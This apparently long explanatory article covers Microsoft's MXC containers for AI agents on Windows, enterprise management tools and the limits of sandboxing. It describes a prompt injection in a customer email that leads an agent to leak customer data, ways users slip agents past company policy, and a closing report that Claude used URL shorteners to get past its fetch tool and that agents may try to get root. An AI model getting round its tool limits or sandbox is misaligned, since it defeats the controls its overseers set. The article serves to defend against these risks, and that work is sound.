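The agents that most need containment may be the least likely to have it. A careful company with a security team will probably adopt MXC, but a hobbyist who publishes an agent over a weekend may never hear of it, and someone who writes an agent to steal passwords would want to leave it out. Phones avoid this problem by putting every app in a sandbox, but Windows has decades of programs written to run with the user's full access, and many would stop working in a sandbox.

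Millward describes Microsoft's promised Intune policies as applying to agents that have integrated MXC, so company controls won't automatically cover other agents. An administrator would have to block those agents or run them inside something else, such as a virtual machine. A technically skilled user can do the same at home, or use MXC's separate command-line program to start the agent under a policy. That policy has to allow everything the agent needs, including access to its own settings folder and a connection to the model.

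### Sandboxes that agent makers built themselves

Several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had built their own sandboxes before MXC was ready. These two sandboxes were mainly meant to contain the commands that an agent runs, which is also the part Copilot contained first. Anthropic's open-source sandbox-runtime, developed for Claude Code, checks domains with a proxy. OpenAI's sandbox for Codex uses different system features on each operating system, including Windows.

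Not every agent maker has built a sandbox for Windows. The coding agent Devin has a sandbox that doesn't support it, so Devin won't start on a Windows PC if a team makes the sandbox compulsory. This is safer than running without a sandbox, but the team can't use Devin on those PCs. A shared layer in Windows would save a company like Devin's maker most of the work of adding Windows support to its sandbox.

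Similar settings also have different meanings in separate sandboxes. In Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, an empty list of allowed domains lets the agent contact every domain that isn't denied. In MXC, a policy with no network rules blocks all connections. Someone who moves from MXC to Snowflake's agent could leave the list empty to block all connections and give the agent internet access by mistake. A common format would prevent that mistake, and security researchers could concentrate on one body of code instead of a dozen.

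But if every agent relies on the same code, one flaw in it exposes them all. Agent makers also have to wait for Microsoft to fix problems in Windows. On PCs without the September 2026 update, for example, Copilot's sandboxed PowerShell can lose track of its current folder, and Git commands then fail. GitHub can suggest a workaround, but the proper fix requires a Windows update, and on a company PC the IT department may decide when to install it.

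Even with a shared layer, GitHub had to design Copilot's credential placeholders, prompts for blocked commands and rules for developer tools. One of those rules, rather than MXC, exposes the npm tokens. It makes sense for agent makers to leave basic access checks to Windows, where Microsoft can maintain them for everyone. They still have to test what their own defaults allow and, for code they don't trust, put the whole agent in a virtual machine.

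## How companies control agents through Microsoft's management tools

A developer can decide what one agent may do on one PC. A company with 2,000 PCs also needs to know which agents its employees have installed, and to set limits that employees can't remove. Microsoft's plan for agent security on Windows has three parts: containment, which is MXC; identity, which means telling an agent's actions from a person's; and manageability, which means giving the IT department one place to set limits and watch what agents do. Microsoft finished containment first, and most of the tools for managing it were still in preview in late November 2026.

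### What each product contributes

If an employee installed a coding agent on a work laptop without telling anyone, the IT department would first learn about it from Agent 365, which keeps a list of the company's agents. Microsoft made the service generally available on 1 May (Microsoft, 2026). By Ignite, its November conference for IT professionals, organizations had registered more than 50 million agents, according to Microsoft (2026). That total includes agents in the cloud, so it is weak evidence of how well the service finds agents on PCs. On PCs, Agent 365 combines information from Defender, Intune and Entra. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, Burgerhout (2026) notes that Microsoft's conference summary doesn't explain how this works or what counts as an agent, and would test that first.

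Intune sends settings to the company's PCs. It has one new policy for approved agents that use MXC and another for software the company doesn't want.

Entra manages accounts and sign-ins. Its Conditional Access feature can, for example, block email on a laptop that fails the company's security checks. Nair (2026) writes in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* that a user could get around such a block by asking an AI agent to fetch the information from the inbox. If the agent has its own identity, the company can apply rules to it directly. In November Microsoft was giving Entra identities to agents built on other companies' platforms, including those of Salesforce, Google and Anthropic, and expected to finish in December. Microsoft also announced controls for agents on PCs that restrict a risky agent without affecting the employee's own access.

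Defender looks for attacks while an agent is working. A company can run this runtime protection in Audit mode to see what Defender would have stopped, then switch to Block mode. According to Burgerhout, it covers Claude Code, Claude Desktop and several versions of GitHub Copilot directly, and OpenClaw and ChatGPT's desktop apps through their network traffic. *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune* (Nair, 2026) explains that the company has to connect its PCs to Defender for Endpoint, the business version of Defender, and run Microsoft's antivirus in active mode. A company that relies on another maker's antivirus may therefore have to switch.

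Purview protects data based on its content. A company can use Purview to label a document as confidential and limit where people may send it. This could fill a gap in MXC, which grants access by folder regardless of what the files contain. It is less clear how well Purview's limits work when a local agent handles the file. Microsoft lists Purview as a source of information about agents on Windows, and Purview shows an agent's risk rating, but neither the information nor the rating stops an agent from copying a file.

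### From the administrator's screen to a blocked file

The Intune policy for MXC sets the most that an agent's container can have. Microsoft calls this limit a ceiling. Suppose the company in the website example keeps the keys to its servers in `C:\keys`, and an administrator wants no agent to read them. The policy would work like this:

1. The administrator opens Intune, goes to "Endpoint security" and then "Agent containment (Preview)", and creates a policy. Nair names the sample policy "Development default".
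2. The administrator chooses read-write access for `C:\work`, read-only access for `C:\deploy\server-config` and "deny" for `C:\keys`. A separate setting allows connections to the internet.
3. The administrator applies the policy to all known agents that use MXC, or to one of them, and Intune sends it to the developers' PCs.
4. A developer is using GitHub Copilot CLI with its sandbox on. A command fails because it needs a key, so the developer adds `C:\keys` to the folders that the sandbox may read.
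5. Copilot asks Windows for a container with access to those folders. Windows compares the request with the ceiling and refuses it, before any of the agent's code has run.
6. Windows gives Copilot enough information to adjust the request. Copilot can then ask again without `C:\keys`, and Windows creates the container.
7. A script in the container tries to open a key anyway. The container has no access to the folder, and the script gets an "access denied" error.

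The ceiling matters at step 5. Without it, Windows would have accepted the developer's change, and the script would have read the key.

But Windows checks the policy's limits only when an agent asks for a container. Copilot's built-in file tools run outside the container, so the policy doesn't stop them from opening `C:\keys`. If the developer turns the sandbox off, Windows has no request to check. Microsoft said in June that companies could use Intune to require MXC isolation, but the November settings only limit what a container may have. The company should also make the sandbox compulsory in Copilot's settings and forbid employees to bypass it.

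Microsoft limits the first version of the ceiling to process containers and to agents that Defender recognizes, starting with GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. It apparently doesn't yet cover agents that run in a separate Windows session or a virtual machine. If a company writes its own agent with the MXC SDK, Defender may not recognize it, in which case the ceiling wouldn't apply.

Microsoft's guide specifies managed Windows devices but doesn't list editions. The June preview was due to arrive first on the Enterprise and Pro editions of Windows 11, version 24H2, according to TIC's en la Web's *Los contenedores de Microsoft para agentes de IA suenan bien* (2026). Copilot's sandbox, which uses MXC, needs a later version, so a PC that can run MXC may not be able to run the sandbox.

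Many companies couldn't use the policy in November. Microsoft (2026) described it as "rolling out", while Nair reported on 20 November that it was in private preview, which is normally open only to customers Microsoft selects. Burgerhout treats private previews as a sign of where Microsoft is heading and advises against including them in a rollout plan.

### When the developer and the administrator disagree

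Windows applies the stricter rule. If the developer's policy requests more than the ceiling allows, Windows refuses the request. If it requests less, the agent gets only what the developer requested.

| The agent's request | The administrator's ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read and write `C:\work\website` | Read-write | Windows grants it |
| Read `C:\work\website` | Read-write | The agent can read but not write |
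| Write to `C:\deploy\server-config` | Read-only | Windows refuses the request |
| Read `C:\keys` | Deny | Windows refuses the request |
| Read `C:\Program Files\nodejs` | Not listed | Not documented in the guide |

How Windows treats unlisted folders, the case in the last row, could decide whether the policy is usable. If Windows forbids them, the administrator has to list every folder that the developers' tools need, and one omission could stop an agent from starting. If Windows allows them, the policy protects only the folders that have been explicitly denied. Intune has a setting for default behavior that may control this. An administrator can check by requesting access to a harmless folder that isn't on the list.

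A similar question arises when an agent asks for all of drive C, which includes `C:\keys`, without naming that folder. Windows could refuse the whole request or create a container that leaves the folder out. Either would protect the keys, but an administrator should confirm that Windows does one of them.

Intune's network settings are less precise than the developer's. An administrator can decide whether an agent may make external connections or connect to other programs on the same PC, but a developer's policy can also name individual hosts. To let agents reach only GitHub, the company would still have to rely on the developer's list or filter the traffic elsewhere, for example with Microsoft's Global Secure Access service.

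It is also unclear what the administrator sees after a refusal. Microsoft says the agent gets information back, but its description of the policy mentions no record for the IT department. Until Agent 365's promised monitoring of agents on the PC arrives, a company could turn on Windows's own auditing for `C:\keys`, but it would first need to check that the log includes attempts that MXC blocks.

A company can avoid some surprises by watching an agent before setting limits on it. Burgerhout highlights the "learning and permissive mode", which was already generally available in November, because developer tools often have dependencies nobody knew about. If this mode is the same as MXC's audit mode, it is safe only for trusted tools.

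### Agents that the company has not approved

The ceiling does not restrict an agent that never requests a container. Administrators can list unwanted agents by app identifier in Intune's software compliance policy, which was in public preview in November. If Intune finds a listed app on a PC, it marks the whole PC as noncompliant, and Conditional Access can then block the PC from company data until the employee removes the app.

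This works for ordinary desktop apps. KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* walks through an example with ChatGPT Desktop, in which the employee gets an email and a message to uninstall it. But Microsoft says administrators can't yet select editor extensions, npm packages or standalone programs. Developers often install command-line agents in these ways. An employee could therefore install an unapproved agent through npm, run it with full access to the laptop, and still have a compliant PC.

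PCs don't report their apps by default, so an administrator also has to assign a policy that turns on Intune's app inventory first. The inventory covers only PCs enrolled in Intune and joined to Entra.

The policy can also lock out employees who break the rule by accident. Someone who tried an AI app once and forgot about it can lose access to email, files and Teams, even if the app isn't running. KBY Technologies recommends starting with a small group and using Conditional Access in report-only mode, so that the sign-in logs show who would have lost access.

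Defender may be the better tool for an unapproved command-line agent. It recognizes Claude Code, for example, and can block attacks while the agent is running. But to keep such an agent off a PC completely, the company would need to control which programs can start.

### The agent workspace and agent connectors

Microsoft announced an earlier set of controls in November 2025. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes two main features: the agent workspace, then in private preview, and agent connectors, then in preview.

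In the agent workspace, an agent worked under its own Windows account, away from the user's desktop. The user had to turn the feature on, which gave the agent access to some of the user's standard folders, such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures. That default is broad, since many people would save a tax return in Documents. Under MXC, the developer has to choose which folders the agent can access.

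Agent connectors were MCP servers that Windows listed in a registry on the PC. An agent's requests to them went through a proxy, which could ask for the user's consent, record the requests and apply the company's rules. By default, Windows listed only connectors that had a trusted signature and declared what they needed to access. Developers could relax these checks for testing. Administrators could turn the workspace and the connectors on or off through Intune or Group Policy, an older Windows management tool. They could also choose which employees got the relaxed checks.

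Microsoft brought back the separate account in June 2026 as part of MXC's session isolation. It didn't name the workspace or the connectors in its announcement, and there is no clear evidence that either became a finished product. Session isolation may have replaced the workspace, or Microsoft may still be developing both.

The connectors did a different job from MXC. A signature shows who published a tool, so it doesn't help with a script that a model has just written. MXC can limit that script regardless of who wrote it. But a proxy between an agent and a tool can allow one request and refuse another, for example by letting the agent read a calendar but not delete appointments. A container generally can't make that distinction if both requests go to the same program. If Microsoft has dropped the connectors, companies need another way to control individual tool calls.

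### One company defines the rules

Microsoft sells agents, makes the operating system that contains them, and sells the tools that companies use to manage them. TIC's en la Web, a Spanish site, considers containers a reasonable idea but distrusts the way Microsoft sells and packages them.

The problem would exist even if Microsoft acted in good faith. The Intune ceiling covers agents that Defender recognizes, so Microsoft decides which agents a company can manage this way. It started with one from GitHub, which it owns, and one from OpenAI, an MXC partner. A cautious company may reject an agent from one of Microsoft's rivals just because administrators can't set a ceiling for it. In June, Microsoft also planned to let developers mark each function in their code with the access it needs, according to Cloud Native Now. Its Copilot Runtime SDK would then generate the container policy. This would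 save work but make it harder to move the agent to another company's tools.

Microsoft has shown little sign so far of shutting out competitors. Defender protects users of Anthropic's agents, and Entra is adding identities for agents built on Google's and Amazon's platforms. Both help Microsoft's competitors sell to its customers. They also make a company more dependent on Microsoft, because if it left, it would have to replace the protection and identities of all those agents.

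Microsoft publishes MXC's source code on GitHub under an open-source license, so other people can read it, change it and build their own versions. Holmwood's analysis of the preview depended on this access. But Windows enforces the limits, and its code isn't open. Neither is the code for Intune, Entra, Defender and Agent 365. A competitor could copy MXC's policy format but couldn't see how Windows decides that an agent is "known".

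Another reply is that the maker of an operating system has to provide the enforcement. Only Microsoft can change the Windows kernel, and the sandboxes that other agent makers built for Windows also depend on it. This is true, but it justifies only part of Microsoft's plan. Windows could enforce limits from any management product a company chose, if Microsoft documented how to send them. The objection is therefore much stronger against the management tools than against MXC itself.

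### What a small firm can use

TIC's en la Web also complains that announcements like this promise control without explaining what it costs to set up, and that small firms often adopt tools without reading the fine print. The licenses are hard to work out. Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) found that most of the agent features announced in November needed an extra license or an early-access program.

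| Feature | What it requires |
|---|---|
| MXC with a developer's own policy | A supported version of Windows 11 and an agent that uses MXC |
| Basic figures on agent use | A qualifying Microsoft 365 plan |
| Premium features for those figures | Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 |
| Finding local agents with Defender | Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 |
| Defender's runtime protection for agents | Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 |

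The basic figures cover Microsoft's own agents and agents built on its platforms, so a firm can't use them to find out who has installed OpenClaw. Digital Matters found no price for Agent 365 on the Microsoft pages it read. *Centralize Control Over Diverse AI Agents to Prevent Sprawl Risks*, a summary on a small website, gives a price of $15 per user per month. At that price, a firm with 20 users would pay $3,600 a year, not including any Defender licenses.

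Staff time may be the larger cost. Somebody has to find the agents, set the upper limit on what they can do, test it with each developer tool, and help colleagues who can no longer open their email. A large company can give this work to its security team, but in a small firm it may go to the person who handles all the other IT work.

The firm can still use MXC without subscribing to any of the management services. The containers work on a single PC, and a developer can write a policy without Intune or Agent 365. Microsoft also says Defender's protection against prompt injection is available to all Windows customers, including people who use the free antivirus at home.

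Without the management services, a firm has no central list of agents and no central limit on what they may do, so employees can loosen their own settings. That may be acceptable for a firm of eight people, who can agree on which agents to use, turn on the sandbox together and keep the server keys off the PCs where agents run.

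## Whether the protection holds, and what it cannot prevent

A company that runs its agents in containers may conclude that they can't do serious harm. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The policy grants only what the task needs.
2. Something checks every route by which the agent could reach a file, a server or another program.
3. The checks have no flaw that code in the container can exploit.
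4. The agent can't do serious harm with the actions that the policy permits, whether it takes one of them or combines several.
5. Nobody outside the container later trusts something the agent produced there.

Better engineering could bring the first three closer to the truth. The last two concern harm an agent can do while obeying its policy, so they would be a problem even with a perfect sandbox.

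### The preview warning and its removal

In June, Microsoft advised developers not to rely on the containers. Its introduction to the code, *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, warned about overly permissive policies and added that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently." A security boundary is a separation whose maker promises to fix flaws that let code cross it. Microsoft invited security researchers to help with MXC but had not yet made that promise. Crabbox's *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider* passed the warning on to Crabbox users.

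Microsoft deleted the warning on 6 October. By then it had fixed denied paths on Windows and the proxy bypass on Linux and macOS, but there was still a warning on GitHub that programs on Windows could ignore the proxy.

The October notes, also titled *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, point out that the deletion itself changed nothing in the backends. They still describe MXC as a guardrail, which stops accidents but not a determined attacker. Microsoft may now regard MXC as a boundary, or it may have decided that a finished product shouldn't carry a preview notice. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the October launch post, uses the phrase "managed execution boundary" to mean the limit that a developer sets, not a promise to fix flaws.

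### How closely a policy can fit a task

MXC grants access to files, folders and hosts, but a task needs only particular changes. Suppose the website job is to correct a phone number on the contact page. The agent needs to edit one line, but the policy lets it change or delete everything in the repository. The developer could list only the contact page's file, but then the agent couldn't correct the same number in the page footer, which is in another file.

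Integrators make some of these choices for their users. Crabbox automatically makes the whole project folder writable, but it doesn't allow access to every folder where Windows looks for programs, so a user who has installed a compiler in an unusual place has to add it by hand.

Developers can come close to writing a policy that grants exactly what a task needs, but they rarely manage it. The gap matters most for secrets and network access.

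### What the checks cover, and ways around them

Microsoft changed the Windows access check so that it blocks containers by default from any file whose permission list hasn't been adapted for them.

FinShield, which makes a competing sandbox, published some outside evidence for this in its article *تشغيل العمليات الفرعية لـ Python وNode.js داخل AppContainer على ويندوز* (30 November 2026). It tested whether ordinary development tools still work in an AppContainer, both in a plain one and through MXC. In the simplest test, one copy of Python tried to start another, which would print a line of text. This worked outside a container. Inside a plain AppContainer, Python first tried to open NUL, a dummy device that discards anything written to it. Windows refused, and the second copy never started.

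FinShield then tested pipes, the channels through which programs on a PC pass data to each other:

| Action | Ordinary program | Plain AppContainer |
|---|---|---|
| Open NUL | Worked | Refused |
| Create an unnamed pipe | Worked | Worked |
| Create a pipe with a name in the shared list | Worked | Refused |
| Create a pipe with a name in the `LOCAL` list | Worked | Worked |

One of Python's standard libraries uses names from the shared list, so a script can read its files but fail to communicate with another program. The problem was worse in Node.js, which hung during the call that should have started a second program.

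These are compatibility tests, and FinShield has a commercial reason to emphasize the failures. The results in the table are for plain AppContainer, and MXC's setup may change some of them. But they show that Windows blocks requests that a developer would never think to forbid. They also help explain why people end up with loose policies, because someone whose build hangs without an error message will be tempted to turn the container off.

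In FinShield's camera test, recording tools started by four agents, including the command-line versions of Claude and Codex, could take pictures or video on an unprotected PC. None of the tools could connect to the camera from inside FinShield's own container, which also uses AppContainer.

The bigger gaps are in programs outside the container that act for the agent, such as Copilot's built-in file tools or a browser the agent controls. The second premise is therefore reasonable for files that code inside the container opens directly, but often false for the agent as a whole.

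Network checks were the weakest part of the preview. InfoQ considered the lack of outbound filtering important because attackers often use a hijacked agent to steal data. File rules can't prevent this once the agent has read a file it was allowed to open.

### What Microsoft undertakes to fix

Microsoft's published security servicing criteria for Windows set out which flaws it intends to fix in supported versions. A flaw must defeat the purpose of a boundary or security feature that Microsoft intends to service, and it must be severe enough. If it meets both conditions, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance, usually on the second Tuesday of a month. Otherwise, Microsoft will by default only consider a fix for a later version of Windows.

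The criteria name most of the Windows mechanisms that MXC depends on:

| Mechanism | Where MXC uses it | Status in the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| AppContainer | Process isolation | Boundary |
| Separate accounts | Session isolation | Boundary |
| Separate sessions | Session isolation | Boundary |
| Windows kernel | Process and session isolation | Boundary against programs without administrator rights |
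| Hyper-V virtual machine | Windows Sandbox | Boundary between one guest and another |
| Job Object limits on the desktop | Process isolation | Not named |
| BaseContainer and BFS | Process isolation | Not named |
| MXC itself | All backends | Not named |

This is more reassuring than the preview warning, because Microsoft already commits to fixing the mechanisms that provide most of the isolation. But it treats any component it hasn't named, including MXC, as a non-boundary by default. We can't infer much about its plans from the omission, because the document's latest listed revision is dated 20 May 2026, before Microsoft had shown MXC to the public.

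The difference could matter when somebody finds a flaw. Suppose a researcher discovers that code in an AppContainer can open any file on the PC. That crosses a named boundary, and Microsoft could fix it for everyone through Windows Update. Suppose instead that the researcher discovers that MXC sometimes requests write access to a folder that the policy lists as read-only. Windows grants the request, so AppContainer has worked as designed, and the Windows criteria don't commit Microsoft to fixing the bug. Microsoft would surely want to fix it anyway, but agent makers build the SDK into their own products, so each of them would also have to release an update.

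A boundary can also fail before anyone knows about the flaw, since Microsoft commits only to repairing it afterwards. Microsoft doesn't intend Windows Server Containers, which share one kernel, for customers who may attack each other, and recommends Hyper-V isolation in that situation. The same reasoning supports using a virtual machine for an agent that runs a stranger's code.

### The argument over MXC's code

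MXC reached the front page of the developer forum Hacker News on 9 October. According to the October notes, several commenters doubted the quality of its code. The harshest critic, amluto, thought the backend documentation read as if someone had told a recent language model to "make these things work at all costs". This commenter had approximately zero confidence in the result.

Another commenter, kernc, counted about 350,000 lines of Rust in MXC. Size matters in security software because more code means more places for mistakes and more to review. Dannyw replied that the counting tool misreads Rust comments, and that at least half of the total is comments or unit tests. That would leave at most 175,000 lines of working code. This is still a lot, but a PC uses only part of it, because the total covers three operating systems and every backend.

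The speed at which the code changed may be a better reason for caution than its size. By October it had changed so much that a reviewer who approved the June version would have had to start again. The changes also suggest that the design hadn't settled, which fits Microsoft's warning in June.

Amluto's complaint was about how the documentation reads, so it isn't evidence of a particular flaw. Holmwood, who read the June code, found some careful work. For example, MXC looks in a fixed system location for the Windows tool that registers folder permissions, instead of relying on an environment variable. An attacker who can change those variables therefore can't substitute another tool or push MXC into a weaker method. The same code contained the stopgap filter for shared folders, which its programmers knew was incomplete.

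One commenter, rfgplk, claimed to have escaped from the sandbox but posted no evidence when others asked for it. Without a description that others could check, the claim is weak evidence that escape is possible.

Other people questioned the whole approach. Torginus and spankalee preferred WebAssembly, a format for programs that run inside a small runtime and can use only the functions it gives them. This design suits a short script better than a coding agent, which also needs the compilers and package managers that developers already use. Many of those tools expect a normal operating system. Plq asked why Microsoft doesn't package the sandbox from Firefox or Chromium. Attackers have targeted those sandboxes for years. But browser makers write their code to fit the sandbox, while MXC has to run tools that weren't designed for one.

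### No published security test

As of early December 2026, two months after its release, MXC appears to have no public security advisory and no entry in the CVE catalogue, the standard list of known software flaws. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of whether hostile code can escape its containers either. The lack of reported flaws may mean that the containers hold or that few people have attacked them.

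Existing outside work doesn't establish whether the protection holds. Holmwood documented how Microsoft built the isolation, "not whether it holds". Crabbox checked which PCs could start a container, and FinShield checked whether tools run. CodeReport Global warns that general availability isn't a security certification.

Independent performance figures are missing too. Cloud Native Now names no source for its start-up time of a few milliseconds, and the figure for NanVix comes from MXC's own documentation. Speed has some effect on safety because people tend to turn off protection that makes them wait. A developer can estimate the delay by running the same trivial command a hundred times with and without the container.

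### Private data and a permitted website

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to read a folder of customer emails and post a list of the most common complaints on github.com, where the shop's programmers keep a public page of problems to fix. One of the emails contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to include other customers' names and addresses in the post, and the agent does so. Windows lets the agent read the emails and the network rule allows the post, because the policy lists both the folder and the host as permitted.

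The host list still prevents the attacker from having the data sent to their own private server. They have to use a site that the policy permits and that outsiders can read, so an internal company server is a much safer entry on the list than a public site where anyone can read what the agent posts.

More precise network rules would help only a little, since a rule that lets the agent post a list of complaints also lets it post a list that includes addresses. Defender might recognize the injection in the email, and Purview can restrict where people send confidential documents. But an agent can reword what it has read, and both tools may fail to recognize a few addresses in an ordinary sentence as confidential.

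It would be better to split the job into two runs. In the first, the agent reads the emails without web access and writes its list to a file. The owner reads the list, and then a second run, which can't open the emails, posts only that file. Microsoft allows for human confirmation of sensitive actions, which suits this step because anyone can check a list of ten complaints in a minute. If the model runs on another company's servers, the emails still go there, so the owner also has to be comfortable with that.

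### A valid login to a remote service

The same shop has an agent that prepares its newsletter and has a login to the mailing service. The agent misunderstands the task and sends an unfinished draft to all 40,000 subscribers. The container can't distinguish this from a correct mailing, because in both cases a program with a valid login makes an encrypted connection to a permitted host.

One common safeguard is to keep the real key out of the container and give the agent a placeholder, as Copilot does. MXC doesn't manage keys itself, as Varlock's *MXC (Windows)* explains, but it can send web traffic through a proxy on the PC that manages them. In a February 2026 discussion of *Deno Sandbox*, which also uses placeholders, Simon Willison noted that malicious code can't permanently steal the secret but can still use it to do damage. For the shop, a placeholder would prevent a criminal from taking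 the key and sending spam from its account next month, but it wouldn't stop today's draft from going out.

The mailing service has to enforce the limit. If it offers an account type that can write drafts but not send them, the agent should use one, and a person can send the drafts.

*If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes the experience of two Microsoft engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, after a year with Azure SRE Agent, which works on live cloud systems. They assume the agent will eventually do the wrong thing, either because of hostile text in a log or on its own, so they moved control from the model to the runtime, the software environment around it. They also use narrow rights, short-lived credentials, and human approval, but consider such restrictions only half the answer. Credentials that always stay valid let an agent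 work without interruption but increase the risk.

Mehta and Agarwal would reserve human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences. They argue that a person who has to approve every meaningful step is still running the system, just through a different interface. By this standard, changes to a draft don't need approval, but sending the newsletter does, since it happens perhaps once a week and nobody can recall it.

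### A script that the user runs later

The container's policy restricts the agent while it runs, but not a script that the agent writes and the user later runs outside the container. For example, a user might ask a contained agent for a script that renames ten years of holiday photos by date. The agent writes the script and tests it on a few samples inside the container. The user then runs it from the desktop, with the user's full rights. If the script gives photos with the same date the same name, it may overwrite thousands of them.

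With a coding agent this isn't an unusual case, because the whole purpose of the job is to produce code that somebody will run.

The most direct safeguard is to run the finished script in a container too, with a policy that covers only a copy of the photos. Reading the script first also works if it is only about 30 lines long and the user understands it. Nobody will read 3,000 lines with the same care, so for a larger program the developer needs tests and a record of exactly what the agent changed.

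The warnings built into Windows offer limited protection against scripts that an agent writes. Windows puts a label called Mark of the Web on downloaded files so that it can apply extra precautions when the user opens them, but a script that an agent wrote on the same PC would normally have no such label. Companies can also use Windows Defender Application Control, which allows only code that meets the company's rules to run. Microsoft commits to fixing flaws in that feature, but not bypasses that use a program the company permits. If the developers need Node.js, the company has to permit it, and Node.js may then run an agent's script as readily as a colleague's. Microsoft makes no commitment to fix bypasses of Mark of the Web or of AppLocker, another Windows feature for blocking unauthorized programs.

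People also trust agent output other than code. An agent that copies the wrong bank account number into a payment form can cost a firm more than a bad script, and the firm's best protection is to have a clerk compare the number with the original invoice. The fifth premise could be true only if people threw away everything the agent made.

### Accidents, attackers and persistent agents

The argument for MXC as a guardrail is that much harm happens without an attacker. Suppose an agent writes a script to empty a temporary folder inside the project. The script takes part of the folder's path from a setting, but the setting is blank, so the command applies to the user's whole home folder. On an unprotected PC, the script deletes everything there. In a container, Windows blocks deletions outside the project, so the user loses some of the project at worst. This holds even if a skilled attacker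 could escape the container, because the script contains nothing designed to escape it.

Microsoft's launch post says, roughly, that MXC limits the impact when something goes wrong. A container can do that even if it isn't a perfect boundary.

People might take more risks because they have the container. A user who would have watched an uncontained agent may leave a contained one running overnight with the network open. If enough people do this, the containers could prevent many small accidents but contribute to a few large leaks. Nobody has measured this effect. The container probably helps on balance, provided the user doesn't open up the network because of it.

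The distinction between accidents and attackers also leaves out an agent that keeps trying without getting bored. In a talk published by the conference AI Engineer, an OpenAI engineer warned that a model might be so eager to help that it tries to get root, meaning full control of a Linux system. Such an agent has no hostile aim, and neither did Claude when it used URL shorteners to get past its fetch tool, but it tests the limits much as an attacker would. Mehta and Agarwal warn that an agent can bypass any control within its reach with a single tool call.

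A guardrail that reliably stops one accidental deletion may not stop an agent that runs overnight and keeps trying other ways to finish its task. For long unattended work, developers should choose the isolation they would use for hostile code, even if they trust both the project and the person who set the task.
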